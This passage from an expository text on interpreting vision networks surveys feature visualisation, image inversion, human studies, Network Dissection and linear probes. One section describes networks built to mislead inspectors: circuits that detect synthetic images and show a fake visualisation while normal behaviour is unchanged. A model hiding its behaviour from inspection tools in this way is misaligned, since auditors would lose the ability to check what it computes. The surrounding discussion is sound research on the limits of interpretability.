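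If engineers train one copy of CRATE on photographs of dogs and another on X-rays, "compress, then make sparse" describes both equally well. That description isn't enough to determine why the first copy confuses huskies with Eskimo dogs or whether the second relies on the word "portable". To answer those questions, someone would have to find out what the learned subspaces and dictionary entries represent, which is the task that circuit researchers face in InceptionV1.

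The objection has less force against scattering, whose filters are all chosen in advance. Kuo's filters are an intermediate case. We can say exactly why a filter has its weights, for example because it captures the fourth-largest share of the variation among patches. But a filter in a deep layer needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a curve or an eye. Concept bottlenecks instead start with concepts that people have named and train a middle layer to predict them.

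Zhang and colleagues build a convolutional network whose initial weights implement a scattering transform exactly, so every filter starts with a known function. They then train it on labelled images, penalizing the squared distance between the current and initial weights. They intend the filters to adapt to real data but stay close enough to their initial values to keep their original interpretation.

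Limiting how far the weights can move also has a statistical justification. Under a stability condition, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training and test performance that scales roughly as R/√M, where R is the distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. Halving R gives about the same guarantee with a quarter of the images.

They tested the method on four collections of textures, materials and satellite images. With very little training data, it was more accurate than fixed scattering, the same network started from random weights, and a network based on Zarka, Guth and Mallat's design. The trained filters still looked like wavelets. But on the collection least like pure texture, the network based on the earlier design became more accurate than theirs as the amount of training data increased. One would expect this if the original filters suit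 textures but limit the network on other images.

Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of how much the computation differs. Reordering a layer's units can move the weights a long way without affecting the network's output, while a small change to an influential filter may alter many outputs. The method also needs a good starting algorithm. Textures have one because their statistics are much the same across the image, so a single picture is enough to estimate them. Nobody has written down a comparable algorithm for recognising a husky, and the more accurate models use learned dictionaries in its place.

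## Do images made or chosen to excite a unit show what it detects?

To find out what a learned unit in InceptionV1 or a staged model responds to, researchers usually start with images that excite it strongly, either picked from a dataset or synthesised. Since 2020, several groups have tested how much such images reveal, with mixed results.

### Picking images from a dataset

Researchers find a unit's strongest dataset examples by running a large collection of real images through the network, recording the unit's activation for each one and displaying the few with the highest activations.

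A photograph contains many things at once. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that perhaps only part of each image activates the unit, and that it is hard to tell which part by looking. For example, the top images for curve detector 3b:379 include clocks.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) proposed using a "deconvolutional network" to trace one activation back to the pixels that produced it. The method starts with a photograph that excites the unit, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, then runs the network's steps approximately in reverse, one layer at a time.

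Max pooling is the hardest step to reverse, because it normally discards the position of the largest activation. The method therefore records these positions on the way up, in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches, and uses them on the way down:

```
window before pooling     pooling keeps          window after unpooling
1   7                     7, and the switch      0   7
3   2                     "upper right"          0   0
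```

A ReLU then keeps the values positive, as in the original network. Finally, the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each activation back over the patch it came from. The result at the pixel level looks like a fragment of the photograph, containing mainly the structures that contributed to the activation.

Zeiler and Fergus applied this method to a network much like AlexNet and displayed the nine strongest activations for each of several randomly selected units. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and units in layer 3 responded to text and to textures such as mesh. Some units in layer 4 responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs. Units in layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses. The nine photographs for one layer-5 unit seemed to have nothing in common, but the traced images showed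 that the unit responded to the grass in the background.

In "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", Zeiler and Fergus checked their traced images, which project a unit's activation back to pixels, by moving a grey square across some photographs. The unit's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the traced image. This is good evidence that the unit responds to that structure, because the test changes the photograph and measures the effect, but the paper illustrates it with only a few photographs.

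The method also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters mixed very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and its second layer contained artefacts because the first layer's filters moved across the image in large steps. They used smaller filters and smaller steps, and the top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

However, because the switches come from one photograph, much of the layout in a traced image comes from that photograph and not from the unit. The method also can't show how a unit would respond to an image outside the dataset.

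### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Erhan and colleagues had already suggested a method that needs no photographs, called activation maximisation. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, they look for

```
x*  =  the image x that maximises a(x), among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ
```

where ‖x‖ is the length of the image, treated as a long list of numbers, and ρ is a fixed value.

For a linear unit, the answer is the filter itself. The unit's response is w·x, which equals ‖w‖·‖x‖·cos θ, where w is the list of weights and θ is the angle between w and x. With both lengths fixed, only the angle can vary, and the response is largest when θ is zero, so that x is a multiple of w. Take the edge filter from the first section, and measure brightness from mid-grey so that darker pixels are negative:

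```
filter            best image                one bright column
-1   0   1        -100    0   100           0    0   141
-1   0   1        -100    0   100           0    0   141
-1   0   1        -100    0   100           0    0   141

response               600                       424
```

Both images have a length of 245, and no other image of that length gives a response above 600. If the length weren't fixed, no image would be best, because doubling the contrast always doubles the response. In this case, the synthetic image shows everything about the unit except its bias and the scale of its weights.

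No formula gives the image that most excites a deeper unit, because the ReLUs and pooling steps beneath it switch on and off as the image changes. Researchers therefore search for the image. They start from random noise, use backpropagation to calculate how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, adjust all the pixels a little to raise the activation, and repeat. This method is called gradient ascent. Unlike training, it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

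A search for an image that strongly excites a unit could end at a different image depending on where it starts. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points per unit, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they fed each pattern back into the network, it mostly excited the unit they had made it for. But with 20×20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

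### How the penalty shapes the picture

With large networks, plain gradient ascent produces images full of fine, meaningless noise that nevertheless excite the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe these images as a kind of optical illusion for the network. They think the noise comes partly from pooling and from filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A more general reason is that training adjusts a network's responses to photographs, a tiny fraction of all possible images, and leaves its responses to the rest largely uncontrolled.

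Researchers therefore maximise the activation minus a penalty on unnatural images:

```
a(x)  −  λ·R(x)
```

The penalty R(x) is large for images that look wrong in some specified way, and λ sets its weight. One common choice sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise. The 2015 paper *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* introduced several penalties that together gave clearer images.

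A penalty doesn't only remove noise. Suppose a unit responds equally to broad stripes and to stripes four times as fine. Fine stripes have differences about four times as large between neighbouring pixels, so at the same contrast the penalty is about 16 times as high. If c and f are the contrasts of the broad and fine stripes, the search maximises

```
c + f − (λ/2)·(c² + 16·f²)        which gives        c = 1/λ,   f = 1/(16·λ)
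```

The synthetic image shows the fine stripes at a sixteenth of the contrast of the broad ones. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects broad stripes, even though it responds equally to both. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge this problem, noting that penalties on fine detail also suppress real edges.

"Feature Visualization" mostly uses two techniques to reduce noise in images made to excite a unit. The first shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The second adjusts the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colour channels instead of its pixels, scaling the frequencies so that fine detail doesn't dominate. Adding a learned model of photographs produces the most realistic images, but then it is unclear which parts of an image come from the unit and which from the model.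 The paper places these methods on a scale from unconstrained images, which are full of noise, to dataset examples, which are realistic but can mislead through chance associations.

The resulting images look convincing. *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's announcement of the work, describes InceptionV1 as detecting edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. This matches the order Zeiler and Fergus had found in a different network with a different method.

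A single image can still be misleading. The image for unit 4a:143 contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then synthesised several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, but all had a furry texture. Dataset examples, including a spoon with a similar texture and colour, broadly confirmed that the unit responded to fur. But the extra term can add irrelevant details, including eyes. The same technique produced cats, foxes and cars for unit 4e:55, though researchers have since reinterpreted that example.

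The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate the causes of an activation from what merely accompanies them. If a unit responds only to eyes, the search can't increase its activation by drawing the rest of a dog. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the penalty and the search haven't introduced associations of their own. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) adds that researchers can use the method when they don't have the training images.

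### Recovering an image from a whole layer

Studying one unit at a time doesn't show how much a layer retains overall. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took all the activations that a photograph produces in a layer and searched for another image that produces nearly the same ones. If Φ(x) stands for the layer's activations, they minimise

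```
‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²   +   penalty on x
```

where x₀ is the photograph. The search starts from noise and uses only the activations and the penalty, never the photograph itself. Images that reach the same activations look identical to all the later layers, so the differences between them show what the layer has discarded.

They inverted a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. The error in the table is the remaining difference in activations, as a percentage of the typical difference between the activations of two photographs.

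| Layer | Error | What the recovered image looks like |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | almost the original |
| Third convolution | 14.4% | the original, somewhat blurred |
| Fifth convolution | 25.7% | more blurred, but still faithful |
| First fully connected layer | 18.6% | similar parts, but not the same ones |
| Class scores | 8.5% | a sketch, with some parts repeated or moved |

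In a fully connected layer, each unit takes input from every position in the layer below. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image of a flamingo from the last of these layers, or from the class scores, the result had several copies of the flamingo's parts in different places and sizes. The network had recorded that flamingo parts were present but had lost much of their arrangement. The class scores still retained more than the name of an object, since Mahendran and Vedaldi could also recover distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the 1,000 classes.

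The error percentages don't rise steadily with depth, partly because they compare activations rather than images. Mahendran and Vedaldi also used stronger penalties for deeper layers. An image can match the 1,000 class scores closely and look nothing like the photograph. When the two researchers used a much weaker penalty to reconstruct images from the class scores, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural. So the penalty accounts for much of the realism of the images from deep layers.

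Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to invert the representations. It recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. This is stronger evidence that the information survives, because the second network had to recover it from the layer's output for each new image. But the second network also learns what photographs usually look like, and can fill in details that the layer has lost. Neither kind of inversion shows whether the classifier uses the information that survives.

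### Testing the images on people

If an image shows what a unit detects, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units from many layers of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two new photographs in each trial, one that excited the unit strongly and one that excited it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly exciting one. To help them choose, participants saw synthetic images made with the 2017 method, natural photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activation, or no reference images.

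In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Without either kind of image, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with natural images than with synthetic ones, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. With nine images from each extreme, participants scored 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. With only one strongly exciting image, they scored about 65% and 73%. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others, and units that had looked especially interpretable in publications were not significantly easier than random ones. The last result is some reassurance for circuits researchers, whom critics had accused of showing only their best examples.

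Natural images have an obvious advantage in this test because participants also choose between natural images. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units respond to natural images. That is a good reply for explaining everyday behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at identifying what causes a unit to respond, which was the main argument for them.

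Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that excites a unit and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Somebody who knows that a unit responds to eyes and not to faces should do well, because covering the eyes lowers the activation more than covering the ears.

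The study recruited 323 people online, and its main comparison used five groups of 50. One group saw synthetic images, one saw natural images, and one saw no images. A fourth saw a mixture of synthetic and natural images, and the fifth saw natural images blurred everywhere except in the most important patch.

| Aid | Which photograph excites the unit? (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Which covered copy does? (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
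|---|---|---|
| None | near 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Natural images | 92% | 66–67% |
| Mixed or blurred images | not tested | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only slightly higher than the online participants. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scored 63%, without using any information about the unit.

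The test was difficult for reasons that have nothing to do with the aids. In some photographs, the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. A large square is also a crude way to separate an eye from a face. These problems probably lowered all the scores, so 67% doesn't measure how much people can learn about a unit in the best conditions. But they affected every group, and if synthetic images really isolated causes better than photographs do, some advantage should have appeared. (Researchers have since used prediction tests of this kind to compare older networks with newer ones.)

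### Networks built to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's synthetic image can be completely unrelated to its normal behaviour by building such units on purpose. One responds to feathers in photographs, but gradient ascent on it produces an image of a doughnut.

The trick needs an extra classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Let F be the activation of the network's feather unit, D that of its doughnut unit, and k a very large number. A simplified version is

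```
B  =  max(0,  D − k·E)
C  =  max(0,  F − k·(1 − E))
A  =  B + C
```

Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit in which a new unit copies one unit when the input is a photograph and a different unit during gradient ascent. A classifier inside the circuit switches between the two. It was right 99.49% of the time, because gradient ascent starts from noise and produces images that never look like photographs. They used this method to scramble the synthetic images for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the images show the Mona Lisa.

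A second method works without a classifier, because synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters to a residual network that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything seen in photographs, and then determine the unit's output. The synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

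Few networks contain deliberate traps, and Geirhos and colleagues present theirs as a proof of concept. The danger is more serious for an inspector who relies on synthetic images to examine a company's network. An inspector who also read the weights would be more likely to notice a classifier connected straight to the pixels.

They then looked for a similar effect in an ordinary InceptionV1. The units of its last layer have known meanings, so a synthetic image for "cat" should excite similar units throughout the network to those that photographs of cats excite. For each layer, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high when the order of the layer's units from weakest to strongest response is similar for two images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

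In the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored around 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. Any two photographs share properties, such as natural colours and a background, that synthetic images lack. A synthetic cat could therefore affect a layer in a way specific to cats and still score 0, because its unnatural appearance cancels the gain. Comparing photographs of cats with synthetic aeroplanes as well as synthetic cats would separate the two effects. The original comparison also covers only images made for the last layer, so it provides little evidence about images for a curve detector, which involve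 far fewer layers. Still, a method that is supposed to explain middle layers should do better than this in them.

Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose you know the images that excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each. Can you predict its activation for other images? In general, you can't guarantee anything better than guessing halfway between the two activations. For any method of prediction, some other unit has the same two extreme images and makes the method fail at least that badly. This remains true for trained neural networks. Even knowing that the unit is linear isn't enough if it has more than one input. Take two units whose inputs both lie between 0 and 1:

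```
unit 1  =  0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2
unit 2  =  0.25·x1 + 0.75·x2
```

Both units have their maximum output of 1 at the image (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so the same images excite them most and least. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.25.

The earlier result that a linear unit's best image is its filter holds when the image's length is fixed. Among images of length 1, the best ones for these two units are about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), which are proportional to their weights. When the only limit is on each pixel's range, every pixel goes to its maximum or minimum, so the image shows only the signs of the weights.

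The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee that these images show what a unit detects, but the images can still be informative. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study predicted most responses correctly from synthetic images. The theorem also applies only to the extremes of a unit's response, and researchers can learn more by looking at images that excite the unit moderately, as Cammarata did when labelling images for the curve detector.

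Supporters of feature visualisation had never claimed that the images were sufficient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and recommended combining it with other tools, as the study of curve detectors did. Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthetic images are useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but object to using them as confirmation. The two sides disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests, although many publications have relied on such images more than either side would recommend.

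### Keeping synthetic images close to photographs

Newer methods try to make synthetic images more like photographs. In 2023, Fel and co-workers introduced magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and adjusts only the phases. This prevents noise from building up, because photographs contain little energy in the finest waves. According to *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), the constraint keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also uses MACO to invert the layers of a vision transformer and to visualise directions that combine several units.

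An image can have typical Fourier magnitudes and still look like nothing in particular, because the phases determine where the outlines are. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that MACO often fills the image with repeated patterns, especially for larger and more recent networks.

VITAL, their own method, doesn't maximise the activation at all. It collects reference photographs that excite the unit and adjusts a synthetic image until the activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution. Suppose a channel has four positions:

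```
synthetic image        2   9   8   7
reference              0   6   0   1       sorted:  0  0  1  6
target                 0   6   1   0
```

The largest synthetic activation gets the largest reference value as its target, the second largest gets the second largest, and so on. The synthetic image has three strong activations and the reference has only one, so the method weakens two of them. This discourages repetition without specifying where the remaining pattern should be.

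Copying photographs brings back the problem of associations. If most birds in the references stand on grass, the method will draw grass for a unit that detects beaks. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit. VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise than MACO's, but they also depend on the choice of references and on whether the estimate of relevance is correct. Like the other methods, VITAL has difficulty with complicated arrangements of objects.

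Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why every such method involves a choice of this kind. Maximising a(x) − λ·R(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under

```
probability of x   ∝   exp(−λ·R(x)) · exp(a(x))
```

so the penalty acts as a hidden assumption about which images are likely. A penalty on differences between pixels amounts to assuming that smooth images are common. Zhou and colleagues replace it with an explicit model of photographs, p(x), and draw samples from

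```
q(x)   ∝   p(x) · exp(β·s(x))
```

where s(x) is the activation and β controls its influence. Imagine three kinds of image that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of photographs and have activations of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 2, they would make up about 43%, 31% and 26% of the samples. The strongest kind becomes much more common, but the others remain, whereas activation maximisation would show only the last.

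For p(x), the method uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the method also moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Some earlier methods steered diffusion models by changing a text prompt instead, but a prompt can't easily describe a feature that has no name.

The new method was tested on DINOv3, a recent vision network, using 100 features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Four people and two language models saw sets of four images, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared meaning from 1 to 4. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that uses prompts.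 The language models also preferred the new method.

These ratings measure how clear the images seem, which may not reflect how well they help people predict a feature's responses, as in Hase's study of explanations. The rating test also left out dataset examples, which outperformed synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. A prediction test comparing the new images with ordinary photographs would be more informative.

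Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model of photographs may favour plausible images and miss patterns that look unnatural but still affect the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi's weakly penalised reconstructions looked unnatural but produced almost the same class scores as the original photographs. A method that draws only realistic images would be unlikely to find them.

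## Do labels, probes and similarity scores show what a layer represents?

Even with a picture of what excites a unit, a person must still decide what the unit detects. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that software can make for every unit or layer. Some compare activations with labelled images, others compare layers with one another, and the newest methods produce written descriptions.

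### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each unit of a network with 1,197 concepts. They assembled Broden, a dataset of more than 60,000 images in which people had outlined objects, parts of objects and materials. It also has texture and scene labels for whole images, and colour labels that software assigned to every pixel.

For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the image and marks the region above that level. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area inside both the marked region and the concept's outline, divided by the area inside either. For one lamp, this might look like

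```
marked by the unit        outline of the lamp
.  .  .  .  .  .          .  .  .  .  .  .
.  1  1  1  .  .          .  .  1  1  1  .
.  1  1  1  .  .          .  .  1  1  1  .
.  .  .  .  .  .          .  .  1  1  1  .
```

in both = 4      in either = 6 + 9 − 4 = 11      IoU = 4/11 = 0.36
```

The real method adds up both areas over all the images before dividing. If a unit's best score is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call it a detector for that concept. This threshold is low. If the marked region and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of 8% of either area is enough to pass. But a much higher threshold would exclude some units that detect large things. For example, if a concept covers 10% of all positions, a unit that marks 0.5% of them can't score above 0.05, even if every position it marks is inside the concept. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold doesn't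 change how networks rank.

To check the labels, they used an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, for which people had already described many units in words. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the units whose descriptions other people had accepted:

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
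| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic labels that people accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours fall from 63% of the described units in the first layer to 6% in the last, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The automatic labels are much less reliable in the early layers, where Broden has few suitable words.

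The order is similar in VGG-16, a deeper network, when software does all the counting. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found units for 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part at the start of the network's last group of convolutional layers. Two layers later, there were units for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The training labels only named scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", yet one unit responded to aeroplanes.

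Network Dissection also provides evidence for training-level explanation. Networks trained on scenes developed more object detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, and a network trained to colour in grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) had found that the number of units detecting each object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in the images, but at 0.84 with how useful it was for telling scenes apart. The task is therefore a fairly good predictor of which objects get detectors, although researchers have to look inside the network to find which units detect them.

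Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score or a misleading label if it detects something that isn't in Broden's fixed dictionary. For example, people described one unit as detecting horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". High-low frequency detectors would probably have the same problem, since nobody had a word for them before the circuits group found them.

### Rotating a layer

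The single units of a layer can match more concepts than random directions in the same layer do. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They made the mixtures by rotating the layer's axes, so no information was lost and later layers could undo the change exactly. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

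Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above the rotated one. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original, so the task didn't require readable units, even though training had produced them.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest that the ReLU is responsible. It acts on each unit separately, which makes the original axes special. Suppose two inputs give a pair of units the values (1, −1) and (1, −2). The ReLU turns both into (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first makes the ReLU output about (1.4, 0) and (2.1, 0), so the next layer receives different values for the two inputs. Only reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers always has the same effect before the ReLU as after it.

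If this is right, rotation should matter less where no ReLU follows. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and again found fewer readable units after rotation. The number stayed the same in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it increased in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this final ReLU. Before rotation, these two networks already had far fewer readable units than the standard ResNet-50. Reading units one at a time therefore makes more sense for older ReLU networks than for designs like ConvNeXt.

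### Whether a "detector" detects

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) object to the word "detector". They asked how often a unit fires for the object it supposedly detects and how often it fires for something else.

Their clearest example is an AlexNet unit that seems to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so a threshold high enough to select only those 60 images misses 95% of them, and the unit didn't respond at all to 72 of them. When the threshold is set to best separate Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above it show something else.

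The last figure sounds worse than it is because Monarchs are so rare, appearing in only about one image in 580. Suppose a unit fires for 95% of Monarchs and 13% of everything else, which is about as well as this unit separated them in Gale and colleagues' measurements. Among their 721,536 images, it would fire for about 1,180 Monarchs and 93,600 other images, so nearly 99% of its responses would be false alarms. Any unit that isn't extremely selective will do badly on this measure. The missed butterflies are stronger evidence, since the rarity of Monarchs can't explain them.

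Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses in three networks. On average, these units responded more strongly to buses than to other images, but they responded just as strongly to many images without buses.

Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper contains a partial reply. Their aeroplane unit, with a suitable threshold, separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy when both groups counted equally. Switching off the four most important units for ski resorts, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy on that scene from 81.4% to 64.0%. These units therefore carry information that the network uses. This is compatible with Gale and colleagues' results, because a weak clue can still help when a later layer combines it with many others. "Aeroplane detector" is a reasonable name for a unit that provides evidence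 of aeroplanes, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the unit detects every aeroplane and nothing else.

### How many units a concept needs

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained one weight per unit for each concept, so that the weighted sum of the units' marked regions would match the concept's outline. They then repeated this with only the most heavily weighted units.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, combinations of about eight units best matched the outlines of parts and materials, compared with 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether an image contained a concept needed about 50 units for most categories, though 15 were nearly enough for scenes. Trained combinations did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of concepts when drawing outlines and 88% when classifying images. Most of the failures involved tiny objects or concepts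 with few training images.

Individual units also took part in several concepts. One responded to the bodies of sheep, horses and cows, and in the first layer about 15% of the units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. The overlap in that layer is partly due to its size, because Fong and Vedaldi tried to outline 682 concepts and the first layer of their version of AlexNet has only 64 units. The unit that responded to sheep, horses and cows might have a single clear meaning, the bodies of grazing animals, that Broden has no label for.

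The numbers show how many units help a linear formula trained afterwards. Extra units usually help such a formula a little, so the numbers don't show that the network itself uses 16 units to represent an object. Fong and Vedaldi's results also give some support to looking at single units. For 82% of concepts, last-layer units with larger weights tended to match the concept better on their own.

The weights for each concept form a direction in the layer, and people can add and subtract these directions. Fong and Vedaldi took the direction for grass, added blue and subtracted green, and found that the closest concept in their dictionary was sky. This is suggestive, but the cosine between the result and the direction for sky was only 0.17, where 1 would mean that the two directions were the same.

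### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with one layer of weights, which researchers train on the activations of a network whose own weights they keep fixed. If h stands for the activations of one layer, the probe calculates

```
probabilities  =  softmax( W·h + b )
```

and training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare such probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. They put one after each block of ResNet-50 and trained it to predict the ImageNet label.

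| Position in ResNet-50 | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 99% |
| After block 1 | 94% |
| After block 4 | 87% |
| After block 8 | 77% |
| After block 12 | 57% |
| After block 14 | 41% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The error falls almost steadily, although no training target tells the middle layers to separate the classes.

This happens even though a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that later layers put the information into a more convenient form. They show a picture of a lion next to a printout of the numbers in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. A probe therefore measures what a simple classifier can read from a layer, which may be much less than the layer contains.

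Some of the information a probe detects may not come from training. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small network for handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers of random weights. Without testing an untrained network for comparison, a researcher might credit training with something that random filters already provide.

Probes for a property the network wasn't trained to predict often work best on a middle layer. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes probes that detect object boundaries in a vision transformer. Their average precision, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, rises from 0.46 before the first layer to 0.83 at layer 5, then falls to 0.62 at layer 12. In a transformer with random weights, it stays near 0.60. So training makes boundaries much easier to detect in the middle of the network, but barely easier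 at the end.

A similar decline occurs when researchers reuse a network to classify new kinds of image. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, attribute it mainly to differences between the new images and those used in training. When the difference was large, probes worked best inside the feedforward part of a transformer block, which processes each patch separately; when it was small, they worked best on the normalised output of attention. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 144,000 such tests on vision and language models, in which the final layer's output, the usual choice, was often not the best. The claim that "layer 12 doesn't represent boundaries" may therefore be true at one point within the block and false at another.

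### Information the network may not use

A probe can find information that the network ignores. ImageNet classifiers tend to judge images by texture when shape and texture disagree, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes probes trained on such images. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. From these figures alone, one would expect AlexNet to classify by shape.

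Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's fully connected layers, which suggests that the network discards some shape information near the end. However, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Shape or Texture* that convolutional networks hold most of their shape information in the last few layers. The two studies used different networks and measured shape differently, so neither establishes definitively where shape is represented.

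The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that this can be a serious problem in a language model. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes to predict it.

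| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
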